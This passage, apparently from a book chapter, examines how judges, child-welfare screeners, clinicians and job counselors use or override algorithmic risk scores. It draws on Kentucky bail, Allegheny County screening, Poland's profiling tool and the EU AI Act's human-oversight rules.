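Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. One earlier felony conviction would have added a point and made this defendant high risk. Judges heard only the level, so they could not tell a 6 from a 13, but a 14 sounded quite different from a 13. They knew that a moderate-risk defendant was more likely to cause trouble than a low-risk one, but the levels didn't give them a probability for either.

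In June 2011 a Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those rated high risk. About 90 percent of cases qualified, but judges had been granting such release in only 32 percent. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cutoff matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. A judge who overrode the recommendation might have accepted the prediction but disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to take.

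### Kentucky's judges go back to their old ways

Bail decisions in Kentucky took a few minutes. A pretrial officer, who was a court employee, interviewed the defendant, calculated the risk score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. Under the new law, the officer had to mention the risk level, and a judge who wanted money bail anyway had to give a reason, though "flight risk" was enough.

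Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The effect on who left jail was much smaller, probably because many of the people whom judges excused from paying would have found the money anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points, about nine times as much.

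By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase in release without money bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The judges used two different tools over this period, because Kentucky replaced its checklist in mid-2013. But the state had not repealed the policy of releasing more people, and if judges had set their own standards over years of similar cases, one would expect them to return gradually to their earlier practice.

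### Mistakes that nobody sees

Habit is only one possible explanation, because judges also have a strong incentive to be cautious. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can show that a person held in jail would have returned to court without causing trouble. McKay describes a man whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay. He spent 83 days in jail before his trial, so there is no way to know whether he would have appeared if released.

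Albright turns this into a simple model in which judges care only about their reputations. A judge requires money bail when:

*chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone*

The first chance is the chance of misconduct if the judge doesn't require money bail, and the second is the chance that requiring it keeps the defendant in jail. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20 percent, and the blame would harm the judge by 10 units. The left side is 2. If requiring money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would harm the judge by 3 units, the right side is 1.5, so the judge requires it. Now suppose the law recommends release, and the judge can say so if anything goes wrong. If that halves the blame, the left side falls to 1 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the predicted risk is still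 20 percent.

Kentucky offered an unusual chance to test whether recommendations influence judges in their own right, because judges there had a risk checklist before a 2011 law added recommendations. Albright estimates that judges were already using the checklist's risk levels in about 80 percent of cases, so the law should have changed little if recommendations mattered only as information.

Albright analyzed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offenses for which the same law directed police to stop making arrests. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Judges still required money bail or ordered detention in more than half of the cases where the law recommended neither.

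A second test compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Part of that gap came from the "moderate" label and from differences in felony records, which would have influenced judges anyway. The gap was 6.5 points before the law, so the recommendation seems to account for the other 6.2. Allowing for judges who had not previously heard the risk levels, Albright estimates the effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the cutoff were released without money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent over that rate.

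The most persuasive result concerns people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, even though no judge needed a checklist to see that they were low risk.

These results suggest that a recommendation can change decisions without telling the judge anything new about the defendant. They don't prove that fear of blame was the reason, because at least two other motives would produce the same numbers. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from a statute and they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

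### Can a score take the blame?

If the recommendation did protect judges, it was more because of the legislature than the software. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges had the same risk levels and still required money from most low- and moderate-risk defendants. New York judges who disliked their state's bail reforms similarly used the law as protection, routinely saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, according to an account that Albright cites.

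A score can also increase the blame for a bad outcome. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics could point out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant is in a similar position to a radiologist who dismisses a correct AI warning, because the advice is on record. Scores may therefore make judges more lenient with low-risk defendants and harsher with high-risk ones, even if the judges' own opinions of them stay the same.

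Officials also respond to the removal of a recommendation. Release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the evidence from Kentucky.

In Sino Esthappan's study *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges often deferred to the score when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety. They said they saw little risk to their reputations if the score turned out to be wrong in those cases. Some also said that scores saved time in hearings that often lasted less than five minutes.

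This pattern is worrying, even though each decision may be reasonable. Judges examine the score most carefully when a mistake would embarrass them, which is not necessarily when the score is least reliable. Someone facing a minor drug charge could lose a job and a home because of a wrongly high score that nobody questioned.

### Overrides and race in Kentucky

Kentucky's recommendations affected Black and white defendants differently. In slides on the same research, Albright compares what judges did after the reform with what would have happened if they had always followed the recommendation.

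| Share released without money bail | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the recommendation had decided | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| What judges decided | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

The 3.3-point gap comes from the checklist, which gave Black defendants higher scores on average, mainly because of missed court dates and earlier felony and violent convictions. The judges' overrides nearly tripled the gap. Black defendants were also less likely to be released without money bail than white defendants with the same scores.

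In relative terms, the racial gap would have been wider under the automatic rule. The rule would have denied release without money bail to 8.5 percent of Black defendants and 5.2 percent of white defendants, making Black defendants about 63 percent more likely to be denied it. In practice, the shares were 63.3 and 54.0 percent, so Black defendants were about 17 percent more likely to be denied it. But the rule would still have been much better for Black defendants. Judges denied this kind of release to about 55 more of every 100 Black defendants than the rule would have, compared with 49 more of every 100 white defendants.

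Most of the disparity came from differences between judges. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded 3.8 points less to the recommendation, a difference of about a quarter of the average effect. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed counties. This explanation is tentative because those counties may differ in other ways, such as being more urban. Stevenson also pointed to geography, finding that the reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends.

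A judge who treated every defendant in the same county alike could still have contributed to this statewide gap. Training individual judges to avoid bias would do little to close it if it comes mainly from some counties adopting the policy while others mostly did not.

### Virginia's judges make allowances for youth

In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for certain felonies. One aim was to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges were free to disregard the advice.

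Judges gave the risk scores some weight. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. According to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), incarceration did not fall despite explicit instructions that the scores should reduce the prison population.

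One reason is that judges systematically went easier on young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises a risk score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider a 19-year-old less culpable than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A judge who gives a young person a lighter sentence than the score suggests may fully agree with the prediction.

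This is the clearest case in which a profession's values explain its overrides. Calling such overrides errors can be misleading. The judges' leniency would have wasted some of the score's value if sentencing aimed only to prevent crime, but sentencing is also supposed to give people what they deserve, which the score was not designed to measure. Virginia could have avoided some of the conflict by deciding beforehand whether age should count against a defendant.

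Brandon Garrett and John Monahan's *Judging Risk* combined sentencing data with a survey of judges in Virginia. It found that the use of risk assessment varied widely across the state and that judges were divided over whether it belonged in sentencing at all. A shared professional culture can't explain why judges use their discretion so differently, although it can explain why they insist on having it.

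### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a more complete rejection. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other criminal justice officials about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania had recently introduced. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it useless or a waste of time.

Pruss argues that this resulted from the way the courts had organized the work, not from judges resenting being told what to do by a computer. Years of public and internal opposition had led the state's sentencing commission to weaken the tool. The final version mainly suggested that a judge get more information about certain defendants, usually in a presentence report on the person's background. Counties already had their own customs about when to order those reports, so the suggestion often added little. Some judges had also received poor information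 about the tool.

Interviews with 23 people are better evidence of why a tool failed than of how often judges used it. The explanation is still convincing because it doesn't depend on judges being unusually stubborn. The breast radiologists at Urbanside also dismissed software that seldom helped with the question they found difficult.

Ignoring a tool may be sensible, but it is not oversight, because a judge who never looks at the recommendation cannot catch its mistakes or benefit when it is right. If the tool's advice had been valuable, Pennsylvania would have lost that value without anyone noticing, because the judges would have made the same decisions anyway.

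### Child-abuse calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, employs call screeners who take reports of suspected abuse and neglect, gather information, and recommend whether to send an investigator. Unlike a judge, a screener has a supervisor in the same office who sees the recommendation and makes the final decision.

Since August 2016 the county's screeners have received a score from 1 to 20 from software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The software uses county records, including earlier contact with child protection, jail stays and public services. A high score means the child's records resemble those of children whom the county later removed from their homes. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip one.

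Screeners hear what the caller says has happened, which the score doesn't take into account, and can ask how the caller knows. A report that a toddler has unexplained bruises could receive the same score as a report that a teenager keeps missing school if the two families have similar records. Screeners can also look up much of the family's history themselves.

A technical fault created a natural test of whether the screeners used this knowledge. In its early years, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed some scores that were too high or too low, and the staff did not know which ones were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with those displayed.

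Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have recommended an investigation equally often for two calls showing 18, even if one should have been 11. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. This is some of the best evidence from real work that people can use a tool's recommendations and still resist its errors.

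The study does not show that the screeners recognized the errors. They may have formed their own view of the family from the records and the call, then given the score some weight. Their decisions would then match the correct score more closely than the displayed one, even if no one suspected a fault. The result for the child is the same either way, but in this case the protection against faulty scores depends on screeners having the time and records to form their own view, and it could weaken if they came to rely on the score instead.

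The recalculated score is what the software would have shown if it had worked properly, and even then it can be wrong about a child's safety. Screeners may find such errors harder to notice than a miscalculated input, which they can check against the file. The fault did not affect families at random, so the calls with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Because the study covers one agency, it can't show whether the supervisors, the training or the information mattered most.

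Supervision can discourage overrides as well as improve them. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed child welfare workers. They found that organizational pressures and incentives, along with workers' knowledge of details the software lacked, affected how much workers relied on the tool. Screeners also face an incentive similar to the judges'. The death of a child whose case they declined to investigate may make the news, but a needless investigation rarely does, even if it frightens the family.

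### Racial disparities among screened families

In Allegheny County, screening workers reduced the racial gap in child-welfare investigations. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of screening decisions and interviewed the staff. If decisions had been based on the score alone, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, but with the workers deciding, the difference was 9 points. The workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

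A smaller gap is welcome if it means fewer pointless investigations of Black families, whose records may be longer partly because the authorities have watched them more closely. It is much less welcome if screeners turned away reports about Black children who were in danger. The racial gap alone doesn't show which happened. The 20-point figure also depends on where the researchers set the cutoff for an investigation, since the county never let the score decide every case.

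Kentucky's judges and Allegheny's screeners both departed from risk scores, but their departures had opposite effects on racial disparity. Whether human discretion makes algorithmic decisions fairer depends on who uses it, for which families or defendants, and what the software recommends.

### Telling good overrides from bad ones

A judge who detains more people than a score recommends will usually see less crime among those released, because fewer are free to commit any. That doesn't mean the judge is good at spotting dangerous people. A fair test has to compare the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations for the same number of releases.

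Suppose a judge releases 50 of 100 defendants, and eight of them miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 50 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only five such cases, the judge did worse than following the scores would have. If it would have led to 11, the judge noticed something useful. But the judge jailed some of those 50 people, so researchers must estimate what they would have done if released. One way is to look at similar defendants released by more lenient judges, in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random.

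The Kentucky studies did not include this test, but some of the overrides are hard to defend. Even after the reform, judges required money or ordered detention for roughly one in five people with no risk factors who were arrested for a misdemeanor. Judges may occasionally have heard something alarming about such a person over the phone, but probably not that often in calls that lasted only a few minutes.

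Allegheny's screeners had a better basis for disagreeing with the scores than Kentucky's judges did. They knew what the caller had alleged, could look into the family's history and had to persuade a supervisor in some of the most serious cases. This may explain the difference between the two groups better than judges' independence and screeners' having bosses. If both groups had deferred more to the scores, Kentucky's judges would have released more people and Allegheny's screeners would have passed on more of the computer's mistakes.

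## Rules and routines meant to keep human review real

Few reviewers work under conditions as good as those of Allegheny County's screeners. Employers and lawmakers have therefore tried rules, training and checks to stop people from approving whatever the software recommends. Most of these measures make people question the software more often, which helps only when the software is wrong. More questioning could be dangerous with a system like TCAS, which pilots are safer obeying.

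### Answering for accuracy

The simplest remedy is to tell people that they will have to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried this on students who used a flight simulator with an automated aid. Some students learned that the experimenters would evaluate their work and ask them to explain it afterward. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their responses, made fewer omission and commission errors. Making students answer for their speed, or for how well they tracked a moving target, did not have this effect.

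A manager who wants fewer errors has to hold staff accountable for errors. A hospital that praises nurses for clearing alerts quickly is holding them accountable for speed, which may make their checking worse.

Two other experiments had similar results. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this gap disappeared among students the experimenters had made accountable.

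Professional pilots were harder to influence. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of the pilots in their simulator study, performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Perhaps an announcement in a laboratory adds little for people who answer for their decisions every day at work. Conscientiousness may also explain both the feeling and the checking, in which case feeling accountable doesn't cause pilots to check more. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins notes that there is "surprisingly little research" on how accountability and automation fit together.

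In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a paper on accountability between people, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know beforehand that they must explain themselves to someone whose view they don't know. That person must also care about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. If people know what answer the boss wants, they tend to give it. naviHealth's case managers had to account for their decisions every month to managers who had already told them to match the prediction.

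Holding people accountable can also be unfair if the machine is much better than they are. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that users of such systems may interfere more than they should, and that managers may blame users for bad outcomes even when those users were right to trust the system. A manager can reduce this risk by asking what the person checked instead of looking only at how the case turned out.

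### Deciding before seeing the advice

A second remedy is to make people record their own opinion before the software shows its recommendation. The idea is that someone who has already looked at the evidence will notice when the advice doesn't fit. Recording opinions first also gives the employer a record of who changed their mind.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of showing AI findings to veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Eleven saw the image and the AI's findings together. Another eight made a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the AI's findings and could then revise their answer. Both groups read the same two series of 20 images.

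Radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their diagnoses, and they found the AI less useful. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, they rejected a lot of good advice. Radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start benefited only slightly, because they also accepted some of its mistakes. Deciding first did not make the work take longer, so that common objection does not apply, at least for this task.

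Seeing the advice first had little influence on findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal. This is encouraging because deference would do the most damage on those findings. But the experiment had only 19 participants, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

The routine's effect may also depend on how hard the case is. In an experiment with clinicians reading videos of patients swallowing, the two-step order helped on cases of medium difficulty but made clinicians resist the AI on hard ones, perhaps because people are reluctant to give up an answer they struggled to reach. If so, the routine works worst on the cases where a second opinion could help most.

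Other research has found differently about which order is better. In experiments described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when the AI also gave an explanation. Xu, one of the researchers, wants AI tools designed so that doctors think for themselves first.

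In a trial of a diagnostic chatbot, doctors did better with the opposite order. Those who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who consulted it second, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Doctors who consulted it second still did 14.9 percent better than with conventional resources alone. The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the AI-second group 688, a difference that could be due to chance.

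These findings are compatible if the chatbot was usually right, because deferring to a good adviser improves results on average. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and deciding first leads doctors to reject 30 more of its 100 wrong recommendations but also 45 more of its 900 right ones. Even if the doctors replace all 30 wrong recommendations with correct diagnoses, they make 15 more errors overall. Deciding first is more likely to help when the AI is often wrong, or when its mistakes are much more serious than the doctors'.

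A doctor using a chatbot may type in an opinion they have already formed. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that this can make the AI's advice better or worse. If the doctor's diagnosis is wrong, the AI could repeat it, and the doctor could mistake that for an independent second opinion. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors record their first opinion where the AI can't read it.

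### Planting errors

Real bombs and guns in luggage are so rare that an airport screener could work for years without seeing one. To test screeners, software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags, a practice called threat image projection. When the screener reports the weapon, a message explains that it was a test. If the screener lets the bag through, the software tells them they missed it.

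People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. A person reviewing recommendations from software that is nearly always right has a similar problem, and planting errors among the recommendations could keep them from getting used to agreeing.

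An employer could adapt the method by adding a few wrong recommendations to a reviewer's queue and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. This would measure how often the reviewer catches the machine's mistakes, which ordinary records leave out. The employer would also need to count the good recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) is the closest test. In the study, 24 participants in a simulated control room used an automated aid to diagnose faults. Those who had experienced the aid failing during training checked its later diagnoses significantly more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. Experiencing a failure may therefore persuade people more than hearing that failures are possible.

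Judging one reviewer's accuracy takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 scores 70 percent, but their true ability could be anywhere from just under 50 percent to about 85. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to roughly 60 to 80 percent. At one planted error per working day, that would take about five months, so the method is better suited to comparing departments than to disciplining individuals.

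Testing reviewers with planted mistakes also covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. American airports were already projecting fake threat images onto X-ray screens in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover investigators had gotten mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those items were on the investigators' bodies and never went through an X-ray machine, so the result doesn't directly measure how well the images worked. But it shows that a security organization can test its staff every day and still miss serious weaknesses.

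Hiding tests in normal work would require stronger safeguards in medicine than in baggage screening. Holding a suitcase for a few seconds while the software reveals the test does little harm, but a false sepsis alert might pull a nurse away from someone who is really ill. Practice cases outside the normal queue would be safer, though staff who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

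### Teaching juniors to speak up

In the early 1980s, after NASA found that pilot error played a part in most crashes, airlines developed crew resource management, the teamwork training that the Tupolev's copilot had not yet taken. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues describe the attitudes this training has to overcome in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*. They surveyed more than 15,000 pilots in over 20 countries and found a widespread belief that emergencies did not impair their judgment. "Checklists are for the lame and weak," one pilot said in a training seminar.

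There is good evidence that the training changes behavior, but less evidence that it prevents crashes. *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), a review of 58 published accounts by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, found that participants generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterward. The review could not establish an effect on safety, partly because crashes are too rare to be a useful measure.

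Surgical deaths are common enough for researchers to compare death rates between hospitals. Julia Neily and colleagues studied a similar program in American veterans' hospitals in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010). The annual death rate after surgery fell by 18 percent at 74 trained hospitals and by 7 percent at 34 that had not yet received the training. The hospitals were not assigned to training at random, and the program included checklists and coaching, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from people speaking up.

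None of this shows that people who learn to contradict a captain or surgeon will also contradict a computer. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional crews in a simulator. Two-person crews showed the same automation bias as pilots flying alone. Neither training about the bias nor display prompts to verify the automation's reports made a difference. This makes it seem less likely that a course alone will work, although the example of West Point's cadets suggests that a longer education might.

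Teamwork training helps when one person has noticed a problem and is afraid to say so. It doesn't address automation bias, because if both pilots believe the computer, neither has an objection to raise. At Überlingen, the copilot needed courage to defend the machine's recommendation against his chief pilot, so better teamwork there would have meant more deference to the machine.

Rank may still influence how people treat a computer. Helmreich and colleagues found that pilots from countries where juniors seldom question superiors liked automation more and were more likely to use it in all circumstances. They suggest some crews may see the computer as a high-status colleague whom nobody should question. If that is right, training could present it as a junior colleague whose work always needs checking. The theory is based on questionnaires, though, and pilots' answers don't always match what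 they do.

An employer can also waste the training by ignoring what people report. In Helmreich's surveys, 68 percent of pilots at one airline believed management would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19 percent at another. A nurse who has reported the same false alarm ten times without result may stop reporting it despite the training.

### Counting overrides in Poland

Many organizations already record how often staff change a recommendation, so monitoring the rate takes little extra work. Poland's job centers show how informative this rate can be. From 2014 to 2019, the centers used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, were shut out of most programs.

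The software was a simple scoring system. It took eight facts, such as age and education, from existing records. A counselor entered the answers to 16 more questions during an interview and could then accept or change the resulting profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counselors changed only 0.58 percent of profiles, although 49.3 percent of counselors had changed at least one.

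At that rate, counselors would change 580 of every 100,000 profiles. Even if every change corrected a mistake, the number of mistakes they missed would depend on how many the software made.

| If the software was wrong in | Wrong profiles | Most that counselors could have corrected | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of cases | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 5% of cases | 5,000 | 580 | 11.6% |
| 20% of cases | 20,000 | 580 | 2.9% |

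If the software was wrong in 5 percent of cases, at least 88 percent of its errors survived this review. A low override rate can therefore prove that review is failing, but only if someone has separately measured the software's error rate. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, a later study by the same researchers (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), puts the correction rate below 4 percent. At 4 percent, counselors could have fixed up to 80 percent of the errors, so the conclusion depends heavily on which figure is right for the period in question.

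In Poland, it is difficult even to define an error. The law required profiles to suit people's needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula until it put about 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the other two. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. A counselor could not easily tell whether the system had put someone in the wrong profile.

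Counselors had several reasons to leave the result unchanged. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counselor, and an average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 13 seconds for each of the 24 questions. Changing a profile meant typing a justification, while accepting it required no explanation. A green message on the screen reminded counselors that the system recorded all changes, which the ministry could inspect.

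Counselors in Poland thus had to justify their decisions only when they disagreed with a profile. The ministry could have balanced this by also asking them to justify a random sample of the profiles they accepted. That would have taken more staff time, but an employer short of time could ask for fewer explanations, as long as it asked for them for both agreements and disagreements.

The override rate also missed much of the counselors' influence, because they could shape the result before the software calculated it. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counselor chose "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports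 that some staff adjusted profiles to meet the unemployed person's expectations, while many others accepted the computer's result. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of staff said the tool was useless in their daily work.

A counselor who chooses answers to get a particular profile and then accepts it appears in the records as agreeing with the software. The low rate of recorded disagreement is good evidence that formal review seldom changed anything, but it doesn't prove that counselors always deferred. Their hidden influence was not necessarily beneficial. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counselor chose and had no right to appeal the profile.

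### Why a higher rate is no better

An employer worried about a low override rate might set a minimum rate. Suppose reviewers must change 10 percent of 100,000 recommendations, and the software is wrong in 5 percent. Even if reviewers corrected all 5,000 errors, they would have to change 5,000 correct recommendations to wrong ones to reach the required 10,000 changes. There would then be as many errors as if nobody had reviewed anything.

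Even without a quota, a high override rate can come from harmless rounding, as with some of the children's bone ages at Urbanside, or from judges applying their own policy on bail. It may also mean that the software is bad. If so, the organization should fix or drop it, since a system that needs constant correction may take more time than it saves.

Differences in the override rate between offices or over time are more informative than its level. If one office overrides five times as often as another with similar cases, or if the rate falls by half after managers introduce a time limit, somebody should find out why. The agency should then give a random sample of cases, both accepted and changed, to experienced reviewers who can't see the recommendation or the original decision. Doing the work twice is expensive, but an agency would learn far more from a few hundred of these reviews a year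 than from a dashboard of override rates. The reviews would also catch cases in which the first reviewer and the software were both wrong.

### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further and made human oversight a legal duty. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, public benefits, courts and medical devices. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

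These duties were due to apply to most of the listed uses, including benefits and courts, from August 2, 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the amendments moved the start from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Nobody yet knows how well the duties work in practice.

The experiments suggest that the awareness requirement will be the weakest part. Professional crews who had learned about automation bias did no better than those who had not, and a company could comply by adding a warning even if everyone ignored it. The requirement for authority and support is more promising, because a regulator could ask how many cases each reviewer handles and what happens to reviewers who disagree with the AI. American rules that require a clinician to review insurance denials leave much of this to the insurer.

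Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have verified it separately. If each person independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch three-quarters. But two people looking at the same blurry photograph are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

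The act also has large gaps. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, and it does not cover software that carries out rules written entirely by people. Poland's profiling tool would probably have been excluded as software of that kind, even though counselors hardly ever changed its results.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks laws like this may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Second, because of this, an agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the human who supposedly checks it. The public then gets a false sense of security, and the agency and the software company can blame an employee who had little power to prevent the harm.

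Poland fits this argument well because the ministry could say that counselors made the final decision, while its own software discouraged them from changing anything. Working conditions are part of the problem elsewhere too. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green wants to shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

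One reply is that Green's first claim is too sweeping. Allegheny's screeners were less likely to follow scores that a fault had distorted, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish tool, argues that earlier research focused on people's mental limits and neglected their working conditions. It identifies policy, organization, professionalism and technology as influences on oversight. If counselors failed because they had five minutes and a warning on the screen, an agency could give them more time and remove the warning.

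This reply is right about what people can do, but it doesn't answer Green's second objection. An agency that could improve conditions may choose not to, and still claim credit for having a human in charge. Green's demand for evidence would help. Before launch, an agency could plant errors in a pilot and publish how many its staff caught while working at their normal pace.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it requires more than human oversight. Companies must manage risks and test accuracy, and many public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using a high-risk system. Green wrote about policies that included the 2021 draft, and the final law is clearer about the training and authority that overseers need. But the rights assessments do not require the public approval he proposes, and companies check many high-risk systems themselves.

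His approach has its own drawbacks. Public review takes time, during which people may go without a useful tool or remain subject to worse human decisions. Because reviewers examine the system in general, they also cannot notice that a particular homeless man's answers don't fit the form. Someone still has to be able to correct his case, so institutional approval works better alongside individual review than in place of it.

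In Poland, institutions rather than counselors eventually challenged the profiling tool. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against it, and a court made the ministry disclose how the tool worked. The country's human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that the profiling rules violated the constitution. The court objected to how the government had authorized the use of personal data, not to the accuracy of the profiles. The government stopped using the tool in 2019, after five years of use.
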